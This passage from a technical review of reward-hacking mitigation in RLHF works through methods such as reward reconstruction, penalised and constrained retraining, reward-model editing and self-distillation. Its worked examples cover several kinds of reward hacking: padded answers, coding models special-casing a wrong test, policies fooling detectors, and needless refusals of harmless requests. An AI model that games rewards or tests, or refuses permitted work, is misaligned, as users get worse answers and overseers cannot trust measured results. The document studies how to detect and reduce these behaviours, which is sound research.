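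The opposite mistake happens when nobody has labelled part of the hack. Suppose the 100 examples all show repetition and none show general remarks about the subject, which earn the padded answer 0.9 of its 1.4 points of hacking reward. Those 0.9 points then count as clean, raising the padded answer's clean reward to 3.1, and it beats the thorough answer again. Because the reconstructed reward reflects whatever RLHF changed, it may well contain a hack that nobody has recognised, but the index cannot distinguish that hack from a genuine improvement.

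Revel and colleagues attribute a reward in another way, starting from named features instead of labelled hacks. GPT-4 marked whether each response in the dataset had any of 19 properties, such as helpfulness, eloquence or a refusal, and a regression estimated how many points each property added. A harmless response scored 2.09 points more than a harmful one with the same other properties, and eloquence added 0.81. An auditor could run the same regression on a reconstructed reward and might spot a suspicious preference without any hacked examples, but the list has to include the property behind that preference. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

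## Retraining the policy against the flagged features

Once the reward is split into clean and hacking parts, a developer can retrain the policy with reinforcement learning on a different objective. Beigi and colleagues propose three versions. Clean-reward optimisation trains the policy on the clean reward alone, ignoring the flagged features. The penalised version subtracts $\eta$ times the hacking reward from the clean reward. The constrained version maximises the clean reward while keeping the average hacking reward under a limit, typically 10–20% of its level in the hacked model. All three start from the hacked model and penalise KL divergence from it.

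### Dropping or subtracting the hacking reward

The three answers about resetting a router had total rewards of 2.8 (direct), 3.6 (padded) and 3.5 (thorough but partly padded). The first two repairs score them as follows.

| Answer | Clean reward only | Penalty, $\eta=1$ | Penalty, $\eta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Padded | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Thorough, partly padded | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

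The padded answer drops from first place to last in every column. The thorough answer leads until $\eta$ passes about 1.33. Beyond that, the penalty for its small amount of repetition outweighs the reward for its extra steps, and the direct answer ranks first, which would be worse for a user whose router still doesn't work. Beigi and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1 for their distillation method and don't give a separate value for reinforcement learning.

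A good ranking doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the hacked model. Suppose that the reconstruction and the split are both exact. RLHF then multiplied the baseline's probabilities $\pi_0$ by $\exp(R_{\text{clean}}+R_{\text{hack}})$, and the repair multiplies the result by another exponential. With a penalty weight $\beta$ on KL divergence during the repair, the optimum is proportional to

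$$\pi_0\,\exp\!\Big[\big(1+\tfrac1\beta\big)R_{\text{clean}}+\big(1-\tfrac{\eta}{\beta}\big)R_{\text{hack}}\Big].$$

Clean-reward optimisation is the case $\eta=0$. The hacking reward keeps the weight of 1 that RLHF gave it, and the repair only makes the clean reward count for more. If the baseline gave each of the three answers a third of the time and $\beta$ is 1, the shares change like this:

| Answer | Baseline | After RLHF | Clean reward only | Penalty, $\eta=1$ |
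|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 33% | 19% | 18% | 27% |
| Padded | 33% | 42% | 27% | 12% |
| Thorough, partly padded | 33% | 38% | 55% | 61% |

A smaller $\beta$ would nearly eliminate the padded answer even without a penalty, because its clean reward is the lowest of the three. But padding often leaves the useful content intact, so a padded answer can have the same clean reward as a plain version. If the padded version has 1.2 points more hacking reward, RLHF has multiplied its probability relative to the plain one by 3.3. Optimising the clean reward does not change this ratio at any $\beta$, because both versions get the same reward.

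A penalty of $\eta=\beta$ on the flagged features exactly cancels what RLHF added for them, and a larger penalty makes the policy avoid them more than the baseline did. Beigi and colleagues start $\beta$ at 0.1 and adjust it during training. With $\eta=1$ and $\beta$ still at 0.1, the hacking reward would have a weight of −9, which is a large overcorrection if some of the flagged features are useful.

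Retraining against flagged features could make a policy refuse fewer harmful requests. Suppose a user asks for help with a violent crime. A refusal earns 0.5 points of clean reward and 1.5 from flagged refusal phrases, while a compliant answer earns 0.9 points, all of them clean. The refusal scores higher on the full reward, 2.0 to 0.9, but the compliant answer scores higher on the clean reward alone, and penalising the flagged phrases widens its lead. Refusals of harmful requests did not fall in Beigi and colleagues' tests, probably because the unflagged features or the KL penalty protected them. A developer would still have to check for a fall in refusals after every repair.

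*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides independent evidence that subtracting a penalty can work. The experiments used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to hack during supervised fine-tuning. Each time the training code detected a hack, it deducted a fixed 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward. The hacking rate stayed below 20% while the true reward kept improving. Increasing the penalty also reduced hacking on two sets of programming problems outside the training task, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset. However, the method had access to the true reward or to whether the policy was hacking, which is much more informative than a sum of flagged features.

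### What the constraint guarantees

The constrained version uses the multiplier update described earlier. At any moment it trains the policy on $R_{\text{clean}}-\lambda R_{\text{hack}}$, which is the subtracted penalty with $\lambda$ in place of $\eta$.

The developer still has to choose the limit carefully. In the router example, the hacked policy's average hacking reward is 0.83, so a limit of 10–20% of that level would be 0.08 to 0.17. The direct answer scores lowest, at 0.2, so no mixture of the three answers meets the limit. With a looser limit of 0.25, the policy could give the thorough answer at most one time in six, even though that answer has the highest clean reward. A real policy has many more answers available and averages over many prompts, but setting the limit as a fraction of the original level still leaves out how much of the flagged material good answers need.

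Beigi and colleagues describe the constraint as providing "a guarantee that hacking stays below $\epsilon$ at convergence", where $\epsilon$ is the limit. However, training may not converge, and the constraint limits only the average of a score. It still has one advantage over the cost limit in Safe RLHF, where very safe responses could offset harmful ones. The flagged features can never contribute less than zero, because a feature's strength is never negative and the index flags only features that add to the reward. If their average contribution is at most 0.17, no more than about 12% of responses can score 1.4 or higher, as the padded router answer does.

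This protection covers only hacking that the flagged features measure. In the earlier example where nobody had labelled general remarks as padding, the padded answer had a clean reward of 3.1 and the thorough answer had 3.0, while both had a hacking reward of 0.5. Switching from the thorough answer to the padded one would therefore raise the policy's objective by 0.1 without changing the constrained average. The developer would see the clean reward rise and the constraint hold while the answers got worse.

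A policy trained against a detector may also learn to satisfy the detector while keeping the behaviour. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns more generally that each component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. A low hacking reward after training is therefore weak evidence of success, and testing the repaired model requires a measure that was not used in the repair.

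### The constant in the hacking reward

Beigi and colleagues count the constant $C$, the part of the score that doesn't depend on any feature, as hacking reward. When the penalty is subtracted, this doesn't change the optimal policy, because it lowers every response's reward by the same $\eta C$.

Under the constraint, the effect can be large. Let $F$ be the average contribution of the flagged features in the hacked model, and let the limit be a fraction $q$ of the original hacking reward, $F+C$. The flagged features may then contribute at most

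$$q(F+C)-C \;=\; qF-(1-q)C.$$

With $F=0.8$ and $q=0.2$, the same instruction to keep 20% of the original level has very different effects.

| Constant $C$ | Original hacking reward | Limit | Allowed from flagged features | Required cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.36 | −0.64 | Impossible |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 30% |
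| −1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | None |

The limit in the last row is zero because Beigi and colleagues don't allow negative limits. Any constant above 0.2 makes the limit unreachable, since the flagged features can't contribute a negative amount. The multiplier then keeps rising throughout training, and the policy gives up more and more clean reward to avoid the flagged features. A short run might still look healthy, because a rising multiplier acts like a gradually increasing penalty.

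There is no reason to expect $C$ to be small. The autoencoder rebuilds the network's internal activations by adding its features to a fixed vector. Beigi and colleagues start that vector at the median of the activations, so at the start of training $C$ is roughly the score of a typical response. $C$ is also arbitrary, because adding 5 points to every score would raise it by 5 without changing how the reward network ranks responses. Beigi and colleagues don't report the constant, the final multiplier or the average hacking reward after the repair, so we can't tell whether their runs met the limit.

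Leaving $C$ out of the constraint fixes most of this, but the reconstruction also allows an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If a flagged feature adds 0.3 points to every answer to a medical question, those answers use up part of the limit whether or not they are padded. Subtracting the average hacking reward of the baseline's answers to the same prompt would cancel both constants. But the differences could then be negative, so unusually terse answers could again offset padded ones.

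### Removing hacking directions from the reward model

A developer who has the original reward model can repair it and run RLHF again from the fine-tuned model. That model hasn't yet learned to hack through RLHF, and the KL penalty keeps the new policy close to it, so the new policy doesn't inherit the old shift towards the flagged features.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit only the last step of the reward model, where a list of weights $w$ turns the final activations $h$ into the score $w^{\top}h$. They use pairs of responses in which one is correct and the other contains a specific hack, and keep the pairs where the reward model prefers the hacked response. The average difference in activations between the hacked and correct responses gives a direction for each type of hack. If $P$ is the projection onto the space these directions span, the new weights are

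$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha P w.$$

This is close to what IR³ does with features. If $r_P$ is the part of the score that comes from the hacking directions and $r_\perp$ is the rest, the edited score is $r_\perp-(\alpha-1)\,r_P$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 leaves only $r_\perp$, a kind of clean reward, and a larger $\alpha$ also subtracts a penalty $\eta\,r_P$ with $\eta=\alpha-1$. Liu and colleagues chose values of $\alpha$ from 1.10 to 2.50 for their eight reward models, so every edited model penalises the hacking directions.

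The edit requires no training and few examples. Each direction came from about nine pairs on average, and some from only three. The pairs belong to RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 that Liu and colleagues compiled. Most pairs contain answers to legal and compliance questions. Two attorneys wrote or revised the correct answers, and GPT-5-mini then introduced a single flaw into a copy of each, such as an invented court case or a missing caveat, while keeping the length and structure. The other 419 are general-purpose pairs from an existing benchmark. Before editing, one reward model preferred the correct answer in only 21% of the pairs where the flaw was a missing caveat.

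For each reward model, Liu and colleagues targeted the three or four types of hack it did worst on. They compared the edit with fine-tuning the reward model on the same examples mixed with five times as many ordinary preference pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which the correct response scored higher, averaged over the eight models. In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, the rejected answers are longer and better formatted than the correct ones.

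| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted types of hack | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other types of hack | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

The improvement on the targeted hacks is large and appears in all eight models. In their text, Liu and colleagues report average gains of 21.1 points on targeted hacks and 2.4 on RM-Bench, but their results imply gains of 24.0 and 5.3. They also write that accuracy on the other hacks rose for every model, but it fell for three of them, by up to 1.9 points. RM-Mistral gained 20.7 points on RM-Bench, and without it the average gain would be 3.1. Liu and colleagues also used RM-Bench results to help choose $\alpha$, so the benchmark isn't a fully independent test.

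Some models became less accurate after the edit, although the averages don't show it. One model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, and another's on code fell from 44.2% to 37.1%. The edit presumably removes some directions that the models rely on for correct answers. A policy trained on the first of these edited models could therefore reason worse, even if it pads its answers less.

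To test how much of each hacking direction was general style, Liu and colleagues estimated a style direction from the difference between long and short correct answers. Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on targeted hacks by 0.8 points on average. Removing only what remained of the hacking directions after taking out style raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. A developer who removes only obvious signs of polish might therefore achieve very little. But they measured only how the edited models rank existing responses and didn't train a policy on any of them, so their results don't show whether a policy would find other errors to exploit.

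### Learning sparse features from the start

Another option is to build sparse features into the reward model, so that nobody has to reconstruct or edit it later. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describe each response with 1,024 feature strengths $\theta_k$ and give each feature one weight $\Phi_k$ that applies to every response. The reward is

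$$r(x,y)=\sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k,\qquad \theta_k\ge 0,\ \Phi_k\ge 0.$$

The model learns a probability distribution for each strength and weight instead of a single number, which lets it represent uncertainty about noisy preferences. Training raises the probability of the raters' choices and applies a small penalty when the learned distributions move away from a prior that favours values near zero. Features that don't help predict the choices should end up with very little weight. The method needs no labelled examples of hacks, and it added only 1.3% to the training time of an eight-billion-parameter model.

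Because the strengths and weights can't be negative, a feature can raise a response's score but never lower it. The model can therefore ignore padding, as clean-reward optimisation does, but can't penalise it. It also can't identify a feature as a hack if the raters themselves favoured it.

The results below compare an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with the sparse one. Both use a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 preference pairs.

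| Measure | Ordinary | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset | 68.8% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 64.5% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench | 33.6% | 36.3% |
| Correlation between length and reward on those hard pairs | 0.488 | 0.123 |

The length bias fell sharply, and accuracy rose on all three tests. A larger, eight-billion-parameter model also improved on RewardBench, from 93.1% to 93.6%, but lost 0.1 points on the benchmark's safety questions. When Duan and colleagues reversed a quarter of the training labels, the small model's RewardBench average still rose by 6.5 points, but its reasoning accuracy fell by 5.1 points, the clearest loss.

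On RM-Bench's hard pairs, length and reward became much less correlated, but the sparse model still scored the wrong answer higher nearly two times out of three. It must therefore still reward something else in the longer, better-formatted answers.

One of the 20 features with the largest weights responded most strongly to a reply that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. GPT-5 labelled the feature a mixture of needless refusals, harmful instructions and low-effort answers. Because its weight is positive, the feature raises the score of such replies, though other features may still give a good answer a higher score.

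Unlike Liu and colleagues, Duan and colleagues tested their reward model under optimisation pressure. In a best-of-N test with up to 405 samples, the gold model scored the responses it chose higher than those the ordinary model chose. Judging by its name, the gold model was trained on data from the same preference collection, so it may share some of the biases under test.

They also trained two eight-billion-parameter policies with PPO and measured them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the policies before training, but the individual scores average to gains of 7.5 and 0.2. Nearly all of the first policy's gain comes from two tests, including a rise from 33% to 72% on trivia questions. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so the rise more plausibly comes from a change in how it formats its answers. The second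 policy lost 11.8 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

The evidence on answer quality is somewhat better. On a set of difficult user requests, GPT-4.1 preferred the first policy in 50% of comparisons and the same model before PPO in 22%. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs blind preferred the first policy 51% of the time and the earlier model 31%. These comparisons don't include a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, so some or all of the improvement could have come from PPO itself.

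## Distilling the policy's own clean responses

Those three repairs need reinforcement learning, but feature-guided distillation, the fourth repair in *IR³*, uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A hacked model doesn't hack in every answer, so if it responds to the same prompt many times, some of the responses will probably score well with little contribution from the flagged features.

### Sampling, selecting and filtering

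The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each prompt, sample 16 responses from the hacked model at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that makes likely tokens somewhat more likely than usual.
2. Calculate each response's penalised reward, $R_{\text{clean}}-\eta R_{\text{hack}}$ with $\eta=1$, and keep the response with the highest value.
3. Discard that response if its hacking reward exceeds a threshold.
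4. Fine-tune the hacked model on the responses that remain.

The last step raises the probability of each kept response $y^*$ by minimising cross-entropy, the average of $-\log\pi(y^*\mid x)$ over these responses. Beigi and colleagues make three passes through the examples, without a KL penalty or any further use of the reward network.

They don't give a value for the threshold, and their appendix describes a different filter, which only requires a penalised reward of at least zero. In the router example, the direct, padded and thorough answers have penalised rewards of 2.4, 0.8 and 2.5, so even the padded answer would pass the appendix's filter if it were the best of its 16. A threshold of 0.3 on the hacking reward would instead drop the prompt from the training set, because the thorough answer has the highest penalised reward but its hacking reward of 0.5 is too high. The direct answer,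 with a hacking reward of 0.2, would have passed.

This would happen nearly every time, because the model in that example gave the thorough answer 38% of the time after RLHF, and 16 samples at that rate almost always include it. The direct answer would be chosen only about once in 2,300 attempts. If the developer first removed the responses above the threshold and then chose the best of the rest, the direct answer would become the training example in about 97% of attempts. Changing the order requires no extra computation, since all 16 responses already have scores.

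### Losing the prompts with the most hacking

The prompts that drop out are mostly those on which the policy's behaviour needs correcting. Suppose, for simplicity, that a response's penalised reward is independent of whether it passes the threshold. The selected response is then as likely to pass as any other.

| Share of responses that pass | Prompt kept if selection comes first | Prompt kept if filtering comes first |
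|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 97% |
| 5% | 5% | 56% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% |

The penalised reward favours responses with little hacking reward, which should make the winner more likely to be clean, but in the router example this doesn't help enough.

If half of the responses pass on 1,000 easier prompts and only 5% pass on 1,000 harder ones, selecting first leaves 500 training examples from the easier prompts and 50 from the harder ones. This means 91% of the examples come from prompts on which the model already behaved reasonably well. With so few examples from the harder prompts, the model would have to rely mostly on generalising from the easier ones, which may work, especially if the hack uses the same stock phrases in both. Filtering first leaves nearly 1,000 examples from the easier prompts and 560 from the harder ones.

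A developer could also keep sampling until a response passes. That takes 20 attempts on average when 5% of responses pass and 100 when 1% pass. Easy prompts would need far fewer than 16.

A fixed threshold is also sensitive to the arbitrary constant that the reconstruction allows for each prompt. The constant doesn't affect which of the 16 responses ranks first, but it can push all of them over the threshold and remove a whole subject, such as medicine, from the training set.

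### How far selection can move the policy

Selecting among a model's own samples limits how far the selected responses can move from the model, even without a KL penalty. To calculate the limit, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, provide a useful simplification. They replace each score with its rank among the model's responses, so that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ responses ranks below $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$. Its probability density is therefore $Nu^{N-1}$, compared with 1 for a single sample, and the KL divergence between the two is

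$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N=16$ this is 1.84 nats. Ties between responses make the true figure lower. In the router example, where the model has only three answers, choosing the thorough one nearly every time moves the distribution by about 0.96 nats.

The density also shows that selection makes any response at most $N$ times as likely as before. If the model gives a particular response once in a thousand attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most 1.6% of the time. This bound rules out the extreme policies behind Kwa and colleagues' catastrophic Goodhart result.

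Within its limit, selection is efficient. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for long responses, best-of-N with $N=e^{\Delta}$ earns nearly the same reward as the ideal policy under a cap of $\Delta$ on KL divergence, and that the two policies are close to each other in KL divergence. The proof assumes that each token is independent of the ones before it and that the reward is a sum over tokens, neither of which holds for a real language model. The result still helps to explain why best-of-N has often matched or beaten reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence.

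The relationship also means that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the distance. A second round can go further with fewer samples than a single larger round. If fine-tuning reproduced the best-of-16 responses exactly, choosing the best of 16 more from the new model would be like choosing the best of 256. The limit would rise to 4.55 nats for a total of 32 samples per prompt. However, a second round also selects twice as hard for any error in the score.

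The limit of 1.84 nats applies to the selected responses before filtering, and the fine-tuned model can end up further from the original policy. If only 5% of the selected responses for a prompt pass the filter, a response can be up to 320 times as common among those that remain as among the original samples. Three passes through a small training set can also make the model memorise particular answers. A developer therefore has to measure the repaired model to know how far it has moved.

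### Three methods with similar names

Feature-guided distillation is a form of the rejection sampling that Lambert describes, but it uses the penalised reward and starts from a model that has already learned to hack its reward.

This method is also close to best-of-N distillation, which trains a model so that one sample from it follows the same distribution as the best of $N$ samples from the old model. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of its training responses, so with enough data, steps 1, 2 and 4 have the same target as best-of-N distillation. With one kept response per prompt, the model can only learn that distribution by generalising across prompts. The filter in step 3 moves the target away from pure best-of-N.

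Reward model distillation is a different method. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, published in 2025, Adam Fisch and colleagues train the policy to reproduce the differences between a reward model's scores. For two responses to the same prompt, they minimise

$$\Big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\Big)^2.$$

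The distillation loss is zero when the policy has the form of the optimum under a KL penalty. The method is meant to address a weakness of DPO, which can push the differences in implicit reward between responses towards infinity when it trains on a limited set of preferences. Because any one reward model may be wrong, Fisch and colleagues also distil from a family of them, hoping that at least one reasonably approximates people's preferences. They found that this made the policy more robust when the preference data differed from the preferences that mattered.

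Their method learns from bad responses as well as good ones, while feature-guided distillation discards at least 15 of every 16 samples. But their method has no step that separates hacking from quality. In the router example, the padded answer's original score was higher than the direct answer's, so a policy that reproduced that difference in scores would learn to prefer padding. A developer could combine the two ideas by distilling the penalised rewards, which would teach the policy to avoid padding as long as the flagged features are the right ones.

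### Winners with overestimated scores

Choosing the response with the highest of several imperfect scores favours responses whose scores are too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Suppose all 16 responses to a prompt are equally good and each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score is then 0.88 points too high on average, and the chosen response is no better than the other 15.

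If the responses differ in quality, selection can still help. When quality and error both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores 2.5 points above average, and its quality is 1.25 points above average. Selection becomes a serious problem when errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose quality rises steadily from 0 to 1 with a response's rank, except that the top 5% of responses are hacks with a quality of 0.

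| Samples per prompt | Chance of selecting a hack | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.04 |

Selecting from four samples gives better responses than taking just one, but selecting from 16 gives worse ones. Khalaf and colleagues prove that true quality under best-of-N has at most one turning point as $N$ grows, provided it is bounded. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who can measure true quality on a sample of prompts can therefore find the best $N$ fairly easily. They also study a softer rule that picks a response at random but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance, which weakens the selection without reducing the number of samples.

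In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the damage from reward hacking on reasoning problems with known answers. They sampled up to 512 responses from a three-billion-parameter Llama model and chose among them with an open reward model. They then tried subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual responses. To calculate the penalty, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on the language model's ordinary answers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that a response was unlike those answers.

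| Test | Reward model, best $N$ | Reward model, $N=512$ | Reward minus penalty, $N=512$ | Penalty alone, $N=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the last two tests, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model gave the best results at 512 samples, even though the penalty network was trained only on GSM8K problems. The reward model's scores were evidently unreliable on these tests. A developer using best-of-N can switch the reward model off, but fine-tuning on its choices would have built its mistakes into the policy.

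Beigi and colleagues use far fewer samples, so they should lose less. The same penalty might protect their method from unusual responses that the reconstructed reward scores too highly, but it would do little to reduce padding, because padded answers are typical of a model that has learned to pad.

The penalised reward is most likely to be too high for hacks that the flagged features miss. In the earlier example where nobody had labelled general remarks as padding, the padded answer's penalised reward is 2.6 and the thorough answer's is 2.5, so the padded answer becomes the training example and the repair teaches the model to pad. Scoring the winners again with a reward network trained from a different random seed is a partial check. A fall in their scores would reveal errors specific to the first network, but not errors that both networks share.

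### Responses the model never gives

Distillation needs at least one good response among the samples. If the model gives a good response 1% of the time, sixteen samples have about a 15% chance of including one. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is below 2%.

Average hacking rates can therefore be misleading. The PPO-trained policy in *IR³* refused 23.4% of harmless requests. If it refused each request with that probability, practically every prompt would have a helpful answer among its 16 samples. If it always refused the same 23.4% of requests, distillation would have no helpful answers to the requests it was supposed to fix. The policy presumably falls between these two cases, and a developer could find out where by sampling each prompt repeatedly before choosing a repair.

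The sampling settings can make this worse. Suppose a model opens with a padded introduction 92% of the time and goes straight to the answer 8% of the time, and the two openings differ in their first token. A temperature of 0.8 raises each probability to the power 1.25 and rescales the results so they add up to 100%, which lowers the direct opening to 4.5%. Beigi and colleagues also use top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and drops the rest. If the sampler applies the temperature first, as is usual, the padded opening passes that cutoff by itself at 95.5%, and the direct opening never appears, however many samples the developer takes.

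Sampling at a higher temperature would bring back a kind of answer that the policy has stopped producing, at the risk of more incoherent responses. The developer could also sample from the model as it was before RLHF, or add an instruction such as "answer briefly" while sampling and leave it out during training. Reinforcement learning also struggles with responses that are never sampled, but it samples again after every update, so the policy can reach a rare kind of answer in small steps.

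### Clean answers from a model inclined to hack

Sampling answers with an added instruction, then training on them without it, can teach the model more than the selected answers contain. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) reports a case in which this increased hacking even though every training answer was honest.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. Code could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which counted as a hack. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem, selected ones without hacks and removed any remaining hacks using a language-model judge. They then read many responses and removed two or three hacks that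 the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.

A model trained on these examples with the original system prompt hacked less than before on new problems of the same kind. A model trained on the same examples without that prompt hacked more than before, and almost as much as a model trained entirely on hacks with the prompt left in. One reader of the post objected to the comparison with the hack-trained model, since training on hacks under a prompt that asks for them may mainly teach the model to follow the prompt. That objection doesn't affect the finding that the model trained without the prompt hacked more than the untrained model.

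The most likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the code. Half of the training responses mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test case was wrong. With the system prompt removed, the model learned to think about passing the tests without being asked to. The selected answers were honest, but training on their reasoning made later hacks more likely. Nobody has yet checked this by training on only the code from this dataset.

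The effect also depended on the starting model. Training on the same examples without the system prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked a lot. Every model still hacked more after this training than after training with the prompt.

These results are mildly encouraging for feature-guided distillation as Beigi and colleagues describe it. They use the same prompts for sampling and training and start from a model that hacks often, and both conditions were associated with less hacking in the coding experiment. The risk is greater for models that reason before they answer. A filter that scores only the final answer would let through reasoning about how to please the reward model, so the filter should score the reasoning too. The evidence comes from one small dataset and a multiple-choice version of the same task, and the prompt encouraged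 hacking. A prompt that encourages brevity might pass on a useful habit in the same way, but Azarbal and colleagues didn't test that.

### Subliminal learning

The reasoning in those examples was visible, but Alex Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference from data that never mentions it. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues sequences of random-looking numbers. The researchers keep only outputs that consist of numbers in the right format, and fine-tune the student on them without the system prompt. The student then often names owls when asked for its favourite animal. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues considered a shared base model necessary for this transfer, but Feng and colleagues found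 weak transfer between different base models.

Filtering doesn't reliably stop the effect with ordinary text either. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions. Fixed rules and a language-model judge that has been told the subject remove every answer that refers to it. Students trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference. Later work that Feng and colleagues cite found subtle traces in those answers, which people and models could often identify by reading the data, so a better filter might catch some of these traces.

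*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why filtering is difficult. The teacher's responses are, on average, slightly more probable with the hidden system prompt than without it, and the student can pick up this difference. For single examples, the size of the difference correlated only weakly with the change from one training step, between 0.05 and 0.27. When the researchers grouped examples by the size of the difference and trained a separate student on each group, the correlation after 200 steps was between 0.77 and 0.85. A filter that judges responses one at a time therefore has little information to use, even when the whole set carries a clear signal.

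Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank sets how many independent directions it can use. They found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none with full fine-tuning. The effect also largely disappeared when the system prompts in training and testing differed. In one case, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the training prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt.

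Feng and colleagues attribute the pattern across ranks to using one learning rate for all of them. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Penalising the size of the correction also strengthened transfer, even though developers use such penalties to keep fine-tuning from changing a model too much.

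More complicated traits may be harder to pass on. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found meaningful transfer from a system prompt in only one of four models, and none for a bias such as "AI is superior to humans". However, Liu, Dong and colleagues did transfer harmful behaviour through number sequences, and students that learned from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned responses 29.55% of the time.

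At first sight, feature-guided distillation looks especially vulnerable, because the teacher and the student are the same model. But subliminal learning passes on a trait that the student doesn't have yet, and here the student already has whatever the teacher has. If a model trains on its own unselected samples at a temperature of 1, the average first update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

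Training the policy on its own clean responses can shift its behaviour only through the selection, the filter or the sampling settings. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 slightly strengthens whatever the model already does most often. A hacking tendency that the penalised reward can't detect will probably survive the repair, but the training adds no separate pressure to increase it.

The danger is greater if the developer trains a different model on the selected responses. For example, a developer might take the pre-RLHF model, because it never learned the hack, and fine-tune it on the hacked model's cleanest answers. This closely matches the conditions for subliminal learning, since the teacher and student share a base model and only the teacher has the trait. It is unknown whether a tendency to hack would transfer, because most of the experiments gave the teacher its trait through a system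 prompt, not through RLHF.

Selection can also pass on a trait when the teacher wrote none of the responses. In another setting, Feng and colleagues took response pairs from existing preference datasets and kept those in which a prompt about loving owls most increased a model's preference for the chosen response. Training on these pairs with DPO made a one-billion-parameter model favour owls, and the effect was stronger with a larger $\beta$, which keeps the student closer to its reference. By analogy, if the reconstructed reward contains a preference that nobody has flagged, choosing the best of 16 responses by that reward could pass the preference on even if each chosen response looks fine.

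A developer can limit a worrying trait directly but, as with the flagged features, somebody has to identify it first. Liu, Dong and colleagues estimate how far the student has moved along the trait's direction and add a penalty only when that movement falls outside a narrow band. This reduced misaligned responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

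## What the feature-level defences did to hacking and helpfulness

Beigi and colleagues compared their four defences with ordinary PPO and five baselines. Four of these baselines restrain PPO with a KL penalty, tighter clipping, a reward cap or a length penalty. The fifth, InfoRM, replaces the reward model. The gold reward and the proxy–gold gap come from the synthetic test, the next two measures from the padding test, and the two refusal rates from the over-refusal test.

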